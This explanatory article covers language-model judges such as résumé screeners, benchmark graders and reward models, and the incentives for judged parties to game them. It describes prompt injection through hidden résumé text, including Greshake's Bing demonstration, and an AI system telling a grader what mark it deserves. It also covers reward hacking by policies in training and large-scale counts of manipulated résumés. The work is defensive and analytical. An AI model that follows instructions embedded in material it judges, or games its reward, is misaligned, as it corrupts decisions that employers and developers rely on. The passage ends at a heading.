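# Language model judges whose evaluated subjects write part of what the judge reads

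## What happens when a judge reads text written by the party it is judging?

A language model judge is a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues) used to score, rank or accept other text. Employers use judges to sort résumés, testing organisations use them to grade the answers of competing AI systems, and AI developers use them to produce the scores used to train new models. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Its appeal is mostly scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a judge can work through large sets of responses without human annotators and can give reasons for its verdicts.

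In many of these settings, the text the judge reads comes from someone with a stake in the verdict. An applicant writes the résumé, and an AI system writes the answer that its developer hopes will top a leaderboard. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes this as an inversion of the usual trust between an assessor and the material being assessed. Human recruiters have always read what candidates write about themselves, but a language model receives both its instructions and the material it judges as text. The applicant's text can therefore interfere with the employer's instructions as well as supply evidence.

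The judged party is the person, company or other model that wrote the text under judgment. The operator is the organisation that runs the judge. A screener is a judge that decides which applicants go forward. Gaming means raising the score a judge gives without raising the quality it is supposed to measure.

### From a résumé to a prompt

Suppose a hospital wants to hire a data analyst with three years of SQL (the standard language for querying databases), some knowledge of Python, and experience writing reports for non-analysts. One applicant, Dana Orr, has spent four years at a delivery company. One line of her résumé reads, "Sent the depot managers weekly figures from the company database." She used SQL for this every week, but her résumé doesn't mention it, and she doesn't know Python.

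The hospital's recruiter first writes the task and the criteria in ordinary English. Ashby, which makes recruiting software, advises customers in its guide *AI-Assisted Application Review* to phrase each criterion as if they were instructing a junior recruiter. A program then extracts the text from Dana's file. This text can differ from what a person sees on the page, because a document can contain text that it does not display. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a résumé as two objects, the page images that a human reads and the text that a machine extracts.

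A template then joins the recruiter's words to Dana's. The United Nations University has built a prototype screener, and UNU's *Experimental AI-Assisted Screening* describes its prompt as three blocks: instructions that the recruiter can edit, then the data, then the required format of the output. Graders of AI systems work the same way. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service that the maker of ChatGPT is now retiring, shows a grading message with a placeholder in it, and the software replaces the placeholder with the judged model's output. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, puts the whole operation in one line:

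J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

Here p is the task, r is the response or responses under judgment, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and J is the verdict. The symbol ⊕ stands for whatever method joins p, r and q into a single prompt. The judged party writes only r, but the model receives the whole prompt.

The judge receives everything it reads as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each next token from all the tokens so far. Its verdict is a continuation of the same sequence. Developers insert markers to show where each piece of text comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the marker for outside material means the model should take the content into account but never obey it. However, the markers are also tokens in that sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*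 (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

A comparison with databases makes the difficulty plainer. A programmer can send a database a command and a value separately, and the database engine will then never execute the value, whatever it contains. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no counterpart to this, because inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, only a next token to predict. The post's own example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV and then pastes in the CV. (Engineers have tried to build the missing separation around the model or train it in, an approach called channel separation.)

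Ordinary code usually turns the model's answer into something an organisation can act on. At its more detailed settings, UNU's prototype recalculates the weighted score in code and recounts how many of the required skills appear in the model's list of skills met, so errors in the model's arithmetic cannot distort the result. This is a sensible precaution, but the list still comes from the model's reading of the candidate's documents.

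### Scores, comparisons and rankings

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function P, with R = P(Xₙ, C). Xₙ is a set of n samples, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps worked examples), and R is the result. The form of the result depends largely on n.

When the judge reads one sample, it gives a score or a label, and the operator compares it with a threshold. Talent Fit, a commercial screener, works this way. According to Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, the tool instructs a language model to act as a recruiter, gives it the job description and the résumé, and returns a yes or no with an explanation. It assesses each candidate separately, and no job has a fixed number of matches. If the hospital used it, the verdict on Dana would not depend on what her rivals wrote.

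When given two samples, the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, often rely on such pairwise choices. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes how judges compare two submissions for the same task and how a formula converts the wins and losses into an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess.

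A judge comparing more than two candidates can rank the whole pool. An operator can also build a ranking from separate verdicts, as hiring software tends to do. Ashby's tool marks each criterion as met, not met or undecided for each candidate, and the recruiter can then sort candidates by the percentage of criteria met. UNU recommends a cheap pass/fail round for the full pool, then a detailed ranking of those who did best.

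The form of judgment matters to the judged parties because they can all pass a threshold, but in a comparison or ranking one can rise only if another falls. When a judge ranks a pool in a single prompt, each applicant's text is also part of the input the model uses to assess the others.

### An applicant, a developer, a policy

Dana applies once. She may guess that the hospital uses a screener, but she cannot see its prompt or test drafts on it. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant like her, who has full control over the file and knows that automated screening is common, but has no access to the system.

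A developer that submits an AI system to a benchmark can know a lot about the judge. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes its grading prompts and names the models it uses as judges. This is good scientific practice, but it also means that a developer could test its system against a close copy of the judge before release, then repeat this with its next model.

The remaining judged party is a policy, which is a model being trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that high-reward outputs become more likely. The rewards come from a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling its outputs and rating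 them with the reward model.

Reward models come in two designs. In the older one, which *JudgeStealer* (2026) contrasts with prompted judges, the reward model is a function R(q, a) that maps a query q and an answer a to a single number. It learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer, a⁺, to another, a⁻. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻)])),

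and training adjusts R until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Nobody writes down criteria for such a model; they are implicit in the preference data. The alternative is to prompt an ordinary language model with a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and use its score as the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train models on tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically. OpenAI's guide covers graders for both testing and training, so a judge and a reward model can be the same piece of software in two jobs.

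During training, a judge scores a policy's outputs many times, so the policy can learn to game the judge without intending to. If a phrase happens to earn a higher score, training makes that phrase more frequent, whether or not the answers improve. Engineers call this reward hacking.

### Four ways to raise a verdict

Dana's résumé fails the Python criterion, and the screener is undecided on SQL. She has four ways to do better. Which one is worthwhile depends on what each would require of her and what she would gain. Such tradeoffs are the subject of a theory called strategic classification.

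**Improvement** raises the score by raising the quality being judged. Dana spends the spring learning Python, writes a program that automates her company's weekly report, and adds a line about it. The line is true, and the recruiter can see it. The hospital would also get a better analyst, so the higher score is right.

**Restyling** changes the visible wording to suit the judge and adds no facts or instructions. Dana's line about the depot managers becomes "Delivered weekly database reporting to non-technical stakeholders," which echoes the advertisement. A recruiter sees every word of the new version, which is as true as the old one, and Dana's ability as an analyst is unchanged.

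**Data injection** places concealed or invented facts where a machine will read them. Dana adds a list of skills, including Python and two hospital record systems, that the extraction program picks up but the recruiter cannot see on the page. Her list is false, but an applicant might also hide a list of skills she really has, hoping that repetition will help. Zhang and colleagues use the term only for hidden professional content, with examples ranging from concealed skill lists to fabricated experience. An invented qualification in plain view is harder to classify. Barach excludes it from the study of injection and treats it as a problem of truthfulness. The screener receives the same extracted text whether the claim is visible or hidden, but a recruiter can ask Dana at interview only about a claim that appears on the page.

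**Instruction injection** is text in the submission that tells the judge what verdict to give. Dana adds a sentence telling the screener to pass her. She would normally hide it, since any recruiter who saw it would know what it was for. The sentence can't be true or false, because it is a command and makes no claim about her skills. Instruction injection tries to replace the hospital's task, whereas data injection leaves the task in place and corrupts the evidence, so that a screener can apply the criteria faithfully and still misjudge her.

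All four also apply to other judged parties. An AI system on a benchmark might give a better answer, or the same answer with tidier headings and a more confident tone. It might also cite a source that does not exist, or tell the grader what mark its answer deserves.

### Persuasion and evidence

Real submissions do not always fit these definitions neatly. If Dana adds a visible and true line, "SQL, four years", the screener can change its verdict on her SQL from undecided to met. Strictly, this is not improvement, because she has not become a better analyst, but the verdict is now more accurate and no employer would object. Restyling can also make a verdict more accurate when a clear sentence brings out a fact that a clumsy one had buried. Further polishing can make routine work sound exceptional without a single false word, and it is hard to say at which edit clarifying the work becomes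 overselling it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to state the difference, by writing a judge's score as a sum:

J = r_true + B + ε

The term r_true is the real quality of the response, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases (such as a preference for long answers), and ε is random error. Improving the response raises r_true, while gaming the judge raises B. The equation is useful as long as someone can say what belongs in r_true, which is often a matter of choice. Artificial Analysis has its judges compare some submissions on how professionally they are presented, so polish is part of the quality on that test. A résumé is different because the employer uses it as evidence about a person. Even then, the quality of the writing can be relevant. The hospital asked for someone who can write clearly for non-specialists,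 and the prose of Dana's résumé is some evidence of that ability, unless a chatbot wrote it.

An operator can't solve this problem by having the judge disregard persuasive text, because everything in a résumé is there to persuade. Talent Fit bases its verdict on the job description and the résumé alone, so without the persuasive text it would have only the job description. Ashby tells recruiters to choose criteria that are "objectively verifiable", by which it means criteria that can be proved by looking at the résumé, but a résumé proves only that the candidate wrote something down.

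Benchmarks have the same problem. One of Artificial Analysis's grading prompts restricts the judge to evidence in the submission and forbids it to fail a citation merely because it cannot open the source. Instead, the judge must check whether the citation is present, specific and well-formed. This is probably the only fair rule for a judge without access to the sources, but a carefully invented citation would pass. UNU's prototype goes further by comparing each CV with the candidate's written answers to screening questions, which can expose a contradiction, although the candidate writes those answers too.

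A narrower rule is more promising. The judge should use submitted text as information but not follow instructions in it. This would deal with instruction injection and lose little evidence, since an instruction to the screener to pass Dana contains no information about her. It would not stop data injection, because a hidden list of skills contains no instructions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, once the list is extracted as plain text, it reads like any other part of a résumé. Somebody has to compare the extracted text with the visible page, or check whether the claims are true. Neither check would catch restyling, since every statement is visible and true, and the operator may well want some restyling.

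## When does manipulating a judge pay?

Each of Dana's four options takes some effort. Learning Python takes a spring, rewriting the résumé takes an evening, and hiding a sentence in the file takes a few minutes and some nerve. Her reward depends on the hospital's rule for choosing candidates, and the hospital can choose that rule with her reaction in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game, and much of the later theory starts from that model. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a child's home predicts how well the child does at school, so in theory a school could use it to select pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

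### The institution moves first

Hardt and colleagues call the institution Jury and the people it judges Contestant. Each person has features x, such as grades or years of experience, and a true quality h(x), which is +1 for a qualified person and −1 for an unqualified one. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) any set of features. Each person sees the rule and may then change x into something else, written Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). The change leaves true quality as it was, so every change in this model is gaming. The payoffs are:

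Jury: Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))]

Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, going by their quality before they changed anything. Contestant's payoff is the average verdict minus the average cost of getting it. A person's best response is the change with the largest net benefit:

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises the verdict from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. A person the rule would reject therefore finds the lowest-cost set of features that it would accept, and adopts those features if the cost is below 2. Everyone else keeps their current features.

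Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. Jury's best strategy is to work out how people would respond to each possible rule and publish the rule that does best after they have responded. An institution that fits a rule to last year's applicants skips this step, so its rule suits people who had not yet reacted to it.

Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer had published a similar game in 2011. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) describes it as a sequential game between a learner and a data provider in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this game with a 2012 version in which both sides act at once, so neither can react to the other's choice. Hardt and colleagues kept the sequence of moves but defined the best rule by its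 results on the whole population, whereas Brückner and Scheffer used the sample at hand.

### A cutoff of 70, or 80

Suppose the only feature is a score from 0 to 100, and people whose true score is 70 or more are qualified. Each point of gaming costs a tenth of the prize, so nobody will pay for more than ten points. (Someone who needs exactly ten breaks even. Assume that this person goes ahead; Hardt and colleagues assume the opposite, which matters only at the very edge.)

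| True score | Qualified? | Published cutoff of 70 | Published cutoff of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | No | Stays put and fails | Stays put and fails |
| 65 | No | Buys 5 points and passes | Stays put and fails |
| 75 | Yes | Passes for free | Buys 5 points and passes |
| 85 | Yes | Passes for free | Passes for free |

If the institution publishes its true cutoff of 70, it admits everyone from 60 up because people game the rule. If it publishes 80 instead, the extra ten points offset the gaming, and it admits everyone from 70 up, as it intended.

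The burden of this accuracy falls on the qualified people between 70 and 80. With one applicant at each whole score from 70 to 79, the ten of them spend the equivalent of five and a half prizes to win ten that they deserved anyway. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) calls this spending by qualified people the "cost of strategy". The correction also depends on these people being willing to game their scores. Someone at 75 who thinks that padding a résumé is dishonest will fail, even though she is better qualified than someone at 71 who pads his and passes.

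Most decisions use more than one feature. Hardt and colleagues found a good rule for a family of costs they call separable. In the simplest case, each set of features has a number, moving to a set with a higher number costs the difference, and any other move is free. The best rule is then a cutoff on that number. People can switch freely between sets with the same number, so an institution gains nothing by treating those sets differently. To find the cutoff, the institution takes a sample of people whose quality it knows, tries each candidate cutoff, counts the mistakes that would remain once everyone within reach of the cutoff had moved up to it, and keeps the cutoff with the fewest. For costs in general, even a close approximation to the best rule is NP-hard to find, so no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP.

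This result is awkward for anyone who judges text, because much of a text takes almost no effort to change. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that deleting a web link or a phone number costs a spammer revenue, and that adding words or capital letters costs only a tenth as much. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when they simulated only a little gaming and got the costs partly wrong. This is encouraging, but they chose the costs themselves, called the values "rather arbitrary", and did not test how real spammers would respond to the rule.

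### When a small fixed cost buys any score

The cutoff of 80 worked because gaining eleven points took more effort than gaining ten. With instruction injection, the effort doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Dana needs the same few minutes to write a sentence telling the screener to pass her whether she is one criterion short or six. With data injection, the effort barely grows, since a fifth invented skill is no harder to type than the first.

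In the extreme case, an applicant can get any score for a fixed cost smaller than the prize. At any cutoff up to 100, an applicant with a true score of 10 pays the fixed cost and passes, and so does an applicant at 69. Raising the cutoff to 100 changes nothing, because a score of 100 costs the same as a score of 80. A cutoff above 100 rejects everyone. If 30 of 100 applicants are qualified, the institution can admit all 100 and be right about 30, or reject all 100, be right about 70 and have nobody to hire. No cutoff separates good applicants from bad ones, and neither does any other published rule with fixed verdicts, because if a rule accepts even one possible submission, every applicant gains by paying the fixed cost to send it.

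Some later models fit this case better than one in which each point gained takes effort. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) replaces distance with a graph, in which a line between two sets of features means that a person can turn one into the other. In one version, people can freely make any move on the graph but no others. The result then depends on which moves exist, and the institution has to know the graph to choose a good rule. Braverman and Garg similarly point out that a rule without randomness cannot distinguish between two sets of features if people can switch freely between them.

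Real judges are probably less vulnerable than this. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text with no new qualifications to résumés. The text reliably improved an applicant's rank when the résumés were of similar quality and few applicants used it. When quality varied, it helped less on average, though weaker candidates sometimes overtook stronger ones. The boost therefore looks limited, which makes it easier to deal with. If the text added exactly ten points for everyone, a cutoff of 80 would work again, and qualified applicants could clear it with very little effort. But suppose it unpredictably adds 20 points for one applicant and 5 for another. Then an unqualified applicant at 65 reaches 85 while a qualified one at 72 reaches 77, and no cutoff can admit the qualified applicant without also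 admitting the unqualified one. So it matters how much the boost varies between applicants, as well as how large it is on average.

Something close to the fixed-cost case has already happened with human employers. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, workers apply with a written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models were common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. They explain this with the economist Michael Spence's theory that a signal is informative if sending it takes able people less effort than others. Once anyone could generate a tailored proposal, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. In a simulation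 with no written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the one-click proposal writer that the same site launched in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 52%, and the workers who had written the least tailored letters improved theirs the most. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which require a history of completed jobs. This shift is roughly in line with Hardt and colleagues' result, since it bases the decision on a feature that is hard to fake. A screener that reads only résumés has no such feature unless its operator supplies one.

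### Noisy verdicts

Language model judges can give different verdicts on identical input, whereas Hardt and colleagues assume that the same features always get the same verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical comparisons of AI answers, with the version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The main judge's flip rate was about 5% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. The steadiest judge flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark. At a temperature of 1.0, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports average flip rates near 14% for two judges, and 56% on the worst item. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that the order in which a judge sees two résumés also significantly alters which one it picks, and an applicant can't choose that order.

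Noise can make gaming less attractive. Suppose random error replaces the sharp cutoff at 70 with a chance of acceptance that rises evenly from zero at 60 to 100% at 80. Each extra point now adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning the prize but still costs 10% of the prize's value, so nobody games. The institution's decisions become less accurate, because an unqualified applicant at 65 gets in one time in four. Braverman and Garg prove more generally that if no change to an applicant's features raises the chance of acceptance by more than the change costs, everyone's best response is to leave their features alone.

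This works only if the slope is wide. If it runs only from 68 to 72, each point adds 25 percentage points to the chance of passing at a cost of 10%, and gaming is worthwhile again. Ayyagari's judges were inconsistent mainly on close calls, which suggests a narrow slope, although they were comparing AI systems, not applying a pass mark to job applicants. Even a wide slope deters only people who raise their scores one point at a time. An applicant at 62 who can jump past 80 by adding one easy sentence raises her chance from 10% to certainty, and noise hardly changes her incentive to do so. Noise also helps anyone who can apply more than once. If the errors are independent, an applicant with a 25% chance on each attempt has a 68% chance of passing at least once in four.

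### Guessing the rule

Contestant knows f exactly, but Dana does not know the hospital's rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who estimate the rule from other people's results and then game their estimate. Small errors in the estimate can do a lot of damage. Suppose the cutoff is 80, but applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is 79. Everyone from 69 up to 79 ends at 79 and fails, including all the qualified people whom the higher cutoff was meant to let through. The estimate was wrong only about scores between 79 and 80, but gaming moved a ten-point band of people into that gap. An estimate of 81 would have done much less harm, because most of the same people would have raised their scores a point more than necessary and passed. Hardt and colleagues point out that secrecy may not last anyway, because rules leak and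 outsiders can infer them from results.

People also respond imperfectly to rules they do know. In a user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024), participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, and the bias grew with more features or more uneven weights. The paper shows that such mistakes in gaming can hurt the institution as well as help it. They hurt when qualified people fall short of the bar and unqualified people overshoot it.

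Applicants can now ask a language model for advice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) tested how such advice compares with the theory's best responses in *How Strategic Agents Respond*. They built five decision problems from existing datasets, used a logistic regression (a simple statistical formula) as the rule in each, and sampled 1,000 simulated people per problem. Three OpenAI models were given descriptions of the task and each person, but not the rule, and had to divide that person's effort among the features, weighing effort against reward. The theoretical agents knew which direction raised the score fastest. Their penalty for an effort e was ½‖e‖², so each further unit of effort added a larger penalty than the last. The average increases in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

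| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

GPT-5's advice beat the theoretical best response in two settings. This can happen because the theoretical agent maximises score minus effort, not score alone, and Xie and colleagues note that the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. The models also spread effort more evenly. In the hiring problem, the theoretical agent put nearly all its effort into computer skills, while GPT-4o split most of its effort between computer skills and education.

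Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable proxy for people who follow a language model's advice. That seems fair for four of the settings but not for loans, where the theoretical agent put most of its effort into the number of real-estate loans, which has no effect on repayment in this simulation. The score rose by 0.095, while the borrower's actual quality rose by only 0.001 where the rule matched true creditworthiness, so this was almost pure gaming. The language models mostly recommended earning more, owing less and drawing less on existing credit, which barely moved the score. Their advice probably reflected what a sensible lender would reward, but the fitted rule gave weight to the number of real-estate loans, which no sensible lender would have chosen to do.

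The experiment differs from Dana's problem in that the models produced numbers rather than résumés, the simulated people followed the advice exactly, and the rule was a formula with at most five adjustable features. Still, it suggests that keeping its rule secret protects an institution less than it used to, at least where the rule rewards what an outsider would expect. A job advertisement reveals much of the rule anyway, and an applicant who writes a sentence telling the screener to pass them doesn't need to know the criteria.

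### Text has no list of features

For the Apontador reviews, Hardt and colleagues could list fifteen features and assign a cost to changing each. Nobody can do this for a language model judge, which may respond to any wording in the submission. The hospital therefore cannot run the calculation that produced the cutoff of 80, which requires knowing which changes applicants can make, what each costs them, and how far each moves the score. It could estimate some of this by attacking its own screener, but only for the attacks somebody thought to try.

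The assumption that every change is gaming is also less safe for open-ended text, because some rewriting, like Dana's true line about SQL, makes the verdict more accurate. If the hospital raises its cutoff to offset the effect of rewriting, it penalises a qualified applicant who didn't revise her first draft.

### The general condition

The cutoff example is a special case of a broader comparison. For a judged party deciding whether to game, let p₀ be the chance of acceptance without gaming, p₁ the chance with it, V the value of the prize, c the cost of the effort, q the chance of being caught and L the loss that follows. Gaming pays when

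(p₁ − p₀) × V > c + q × L

If being caught also means losing this job, p₁ should already account for that, and L covers any further loss, such as a ban on future applications. In the cutoff example p₀ is 0, p₁ is 1 and q is 0, so the condition is just that c is less than the value of the prize. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) uses a related sum for writers who face a detector of AI-generated text. The writer gains from the quality of the output and loses from producing it, editing it to avoid detection, and being flagged. The effort of editing belongs in c here too, since an applicant who hides a sentence has to hide it as well as write it.

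Suppose an interview at the hospital is worth $1,000 to Dana, and her honest résumé has a 30% chance of getting one. A hidden instruction would raise that chance to 40%, a gain of $100, for about $5 of her time. If the hospital caught her, it would bar her from all its future vacancies, which she values at $2,000 (L). The hidden instruction therefore pays if her chance of being caught (q) is below 4.75%. Her effort hardly matters here, and whether the instruction pays depends almost entirely on q and L.

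Restyling has no comparable penalty, because every word is true and visible. If a chatbot does the rewriting, restyling pays even when it raises her chance by only one percentage point. Improving her skills by learning Python might raise her chance to 60%, an increase worth $300, but a hundred hours of study at $20 an hour costs $2,000. The study therefore pays only if she expects to apply for seven or more similar jobs.

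The condition also shows who is tempted to manipulate the judge. If each extra point takes effort, candidates just below the cutoff game the judge and hopeless ones don't bother. But the weakest candidates gain the most when one easy sentence works equally well for everybody. An applicant who could raise his chance from 2% to 40% gains $380 from the same sentence that gains Dana $100. An unqualified applicant may also have less to lose from a ban, if the hospital was never likely to hire him.

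V can be very large for a company whose AI system is competing on a benchmark, and the company can spread the cost of studying the judge over every later release. Its main deterrent is the damage to its reputation if someone finds out. A policy in training has no time or reputation to lose, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero unless its developers build a cost or penalty into the reward. When it is zero, training will favour any output that raises the judge's score.

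## How have job applicants gamed automated résumé screeners?

Applicants hid text in their résumés long before language models were used to read them. Employers began sorting résumés with text-searching programs in the mid-1990s, according to Firsthand's *Why Sneaky Resume Tactics May No Longer Aid Job Hunters* (2009). A recruiter entered the skills and experience a job required, and the program ranked candidates by what it found in their résumés. These searches became a standard part of applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to collect and sort applications.

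Keyword search looks for exact words. If the hospital had searched for "SQL" this way, it would have missed Dana, because she never wrote the word. An applicant who knew this had a good reason to add the right words, and some temptation to add ones that didn't truthfully describe them. Packing a résumé with search terms became known as keyword stuffing.

Some applicants hid text in their résumés by making it white on a white page or so small that it looked like a thin line. Others used visible text. Vincent Granville, a data-mining specialist, posted a résumé that mentioned Google, where he had never worked, under a heading about the kinds of employer a recruiter might want to see. He told Firsthand that the wording meant it was "not a lie", and said recruiters emailed him about ten times a week. In the same article, a career coach advised applicants to copy phrases from the job advertisement,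 provided they were true.

Software companies were already responding. Trovix gave a keyword little credit unless it was attached to a particular job, and moved résumés with stray keywords to the bottom of the results. VCG's software highlighted every keyword, which exposed the hidden ones. But the trick did not go away. In April 2010 a job seeker asked the career blog behind recareered's *Should I Use White Font To Get More Keywords On My Resume?* (2010) about hiding an entire job description in his résumé, and the blogger warned him that the dangers outweighed the appeal. RNZ (2018), New Zealand's public broadcaster, quoted an Observer article in which an HR employee at a large technology company recommended hiding the name of a famous university. (The evidence that this ever worked is anecdotal, as Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, points out.)

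HR Grapevine (2022) reported that by August 2022 a former recruitment consultant's video about hiding a job's advertised duties in a résumé in white text had more than 950,000 views. A recruiter said in PennWest's *I Had To Reject The Application* (2022), published a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, that the trick had been going round for years and that selecting all the text on the page exposes it.

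### From keywords to commands

A language model might carry out a command hidden in a résumé, whereas a keyword search can only count the command's words. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described what they called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that somebody else's AI system will later read. Hackaday's *Get That Dream Job, With A Bit Of Text Injection* (2023) recounts how Kai Greshake tried this on a résumé a few months later. He hid text in a PDF, and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing sidebar answered yes when he asked whether he should be hired.

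Job seekers were slower to change. When the Washington Post covered white text that summer, applicants were still using it to paste in keywords or the job description, according to Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (2023). In late 2024, an executive at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup was still discussing keywords. Fortune (2024) relayed his view that the hack worked but might account for only 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one.

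In *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, recruiters, companies and candidates say the use of hidden instructions spread in 2025. One British recruiter found a command addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's résumé only because he had changed all the text to black. Another candidate hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot.

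### What 196,682 résumés contained

These are anecdotes, and newspapers are more likely to hear about strange résumés than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues made the first large count. Working with hireEZ, a recruiting software company, they built software that looks for text a machine would extract but a person would not see. It flagged 1,037 (0.91%) of 113,405 résumés from employers' applicant tracking systems, dating from July 2019 to December 2025. It also flagged 993 (1.19%) of 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's own candidate-matching product, dating from July 2024 to November 2025. In total, it flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

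Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because their software may have missed some cases, but it also raised false alarms. Their hand checks suggest that about 86% of flags were correct, which would leave roughly 1,750 real cases, or 0.9%. They also examined 100 résumés that the software had passed as clean and found nothing hidden. However, zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% among such résumés, which would be several times the number they flagged. So 1% is a reasonable central estimate, though the true figure could be further above it than below. The estimate also excludes lies told in plain view, since the software looked only for concealment.

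Data injection, in which applicants hide qualifications rather than instructions, made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer set and 95.7% in the older one. Applicants most often hid lists of skills, but some hid work experience, credentials or requirements copied from the job posting. These percentages imply that only about 139 résumés, or one in 1,400 of all those examined, contained hidden instructions. Much of the publicity left out this distinction. Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), described all the flagged résumés, 1% of the total, as containing hidden instructions.

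Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer hiding keywords to hiding commands for a language model because keywords work with more kinds of software. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job's requirements. A hidden command may be lost in the sorting, whereas a hidden skill ends up in the skills field. This is plausible, but habit could explain the preference just as well, since applicants had been hiding keywords for at least fifteen years.

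The study cannot show whether either method works, or which works better. The résumés came without records of employers' decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live hiring systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants.

### A rise, then a fall

In the older set, the software flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in each half-year from late 2019 to late 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The newer set starts too late to show the rise, but its rate also fell, from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. The counts behind these rates are small. An average half-year in the older set has about 8,700 résumés, and 0.67% of that is fewer than 60.

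This fits poorly with the claim in the same paper's abstract that prevalence has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years". That claim would have been fair at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 it was true only of the number of flagged résumés, and only in the newer set. The researchers estimated that number by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés the product received, and it grew because the total grew faster than the rate fell.

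Kingery reports a sevenfold rise in manipulation between July 2024 and November 2025, the same period the newer set covers. The rate fell by about a third over those months, so the figure must refer to the count, and it doesn't show that applicants became more willing to cheat. A sevenfold rise in the count would mean that the number of résumés passing through the product rose roughly tenfold. That could reflect more customers for hireEZ or more applications per vacancy, and either would give employers more manipulated résumés to deal with.

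Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in 2024 to publicity about prompt injection, and the later fall to applicants' fear of being caught. Nobody has tested either explanation. The recruiters who told the Times that the practice took off in 2025 were talking about instructions, so their account doesn't necessarily contradict the fall. Instructions made up 9.5% of flagged résumés in the newer set, compared with 4.3% in the older one, which goes back to 2019. Instructions may therefore have become more common while hidden keywords, which make up most of the total, became less common.

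### Estimates from 1% to 41%

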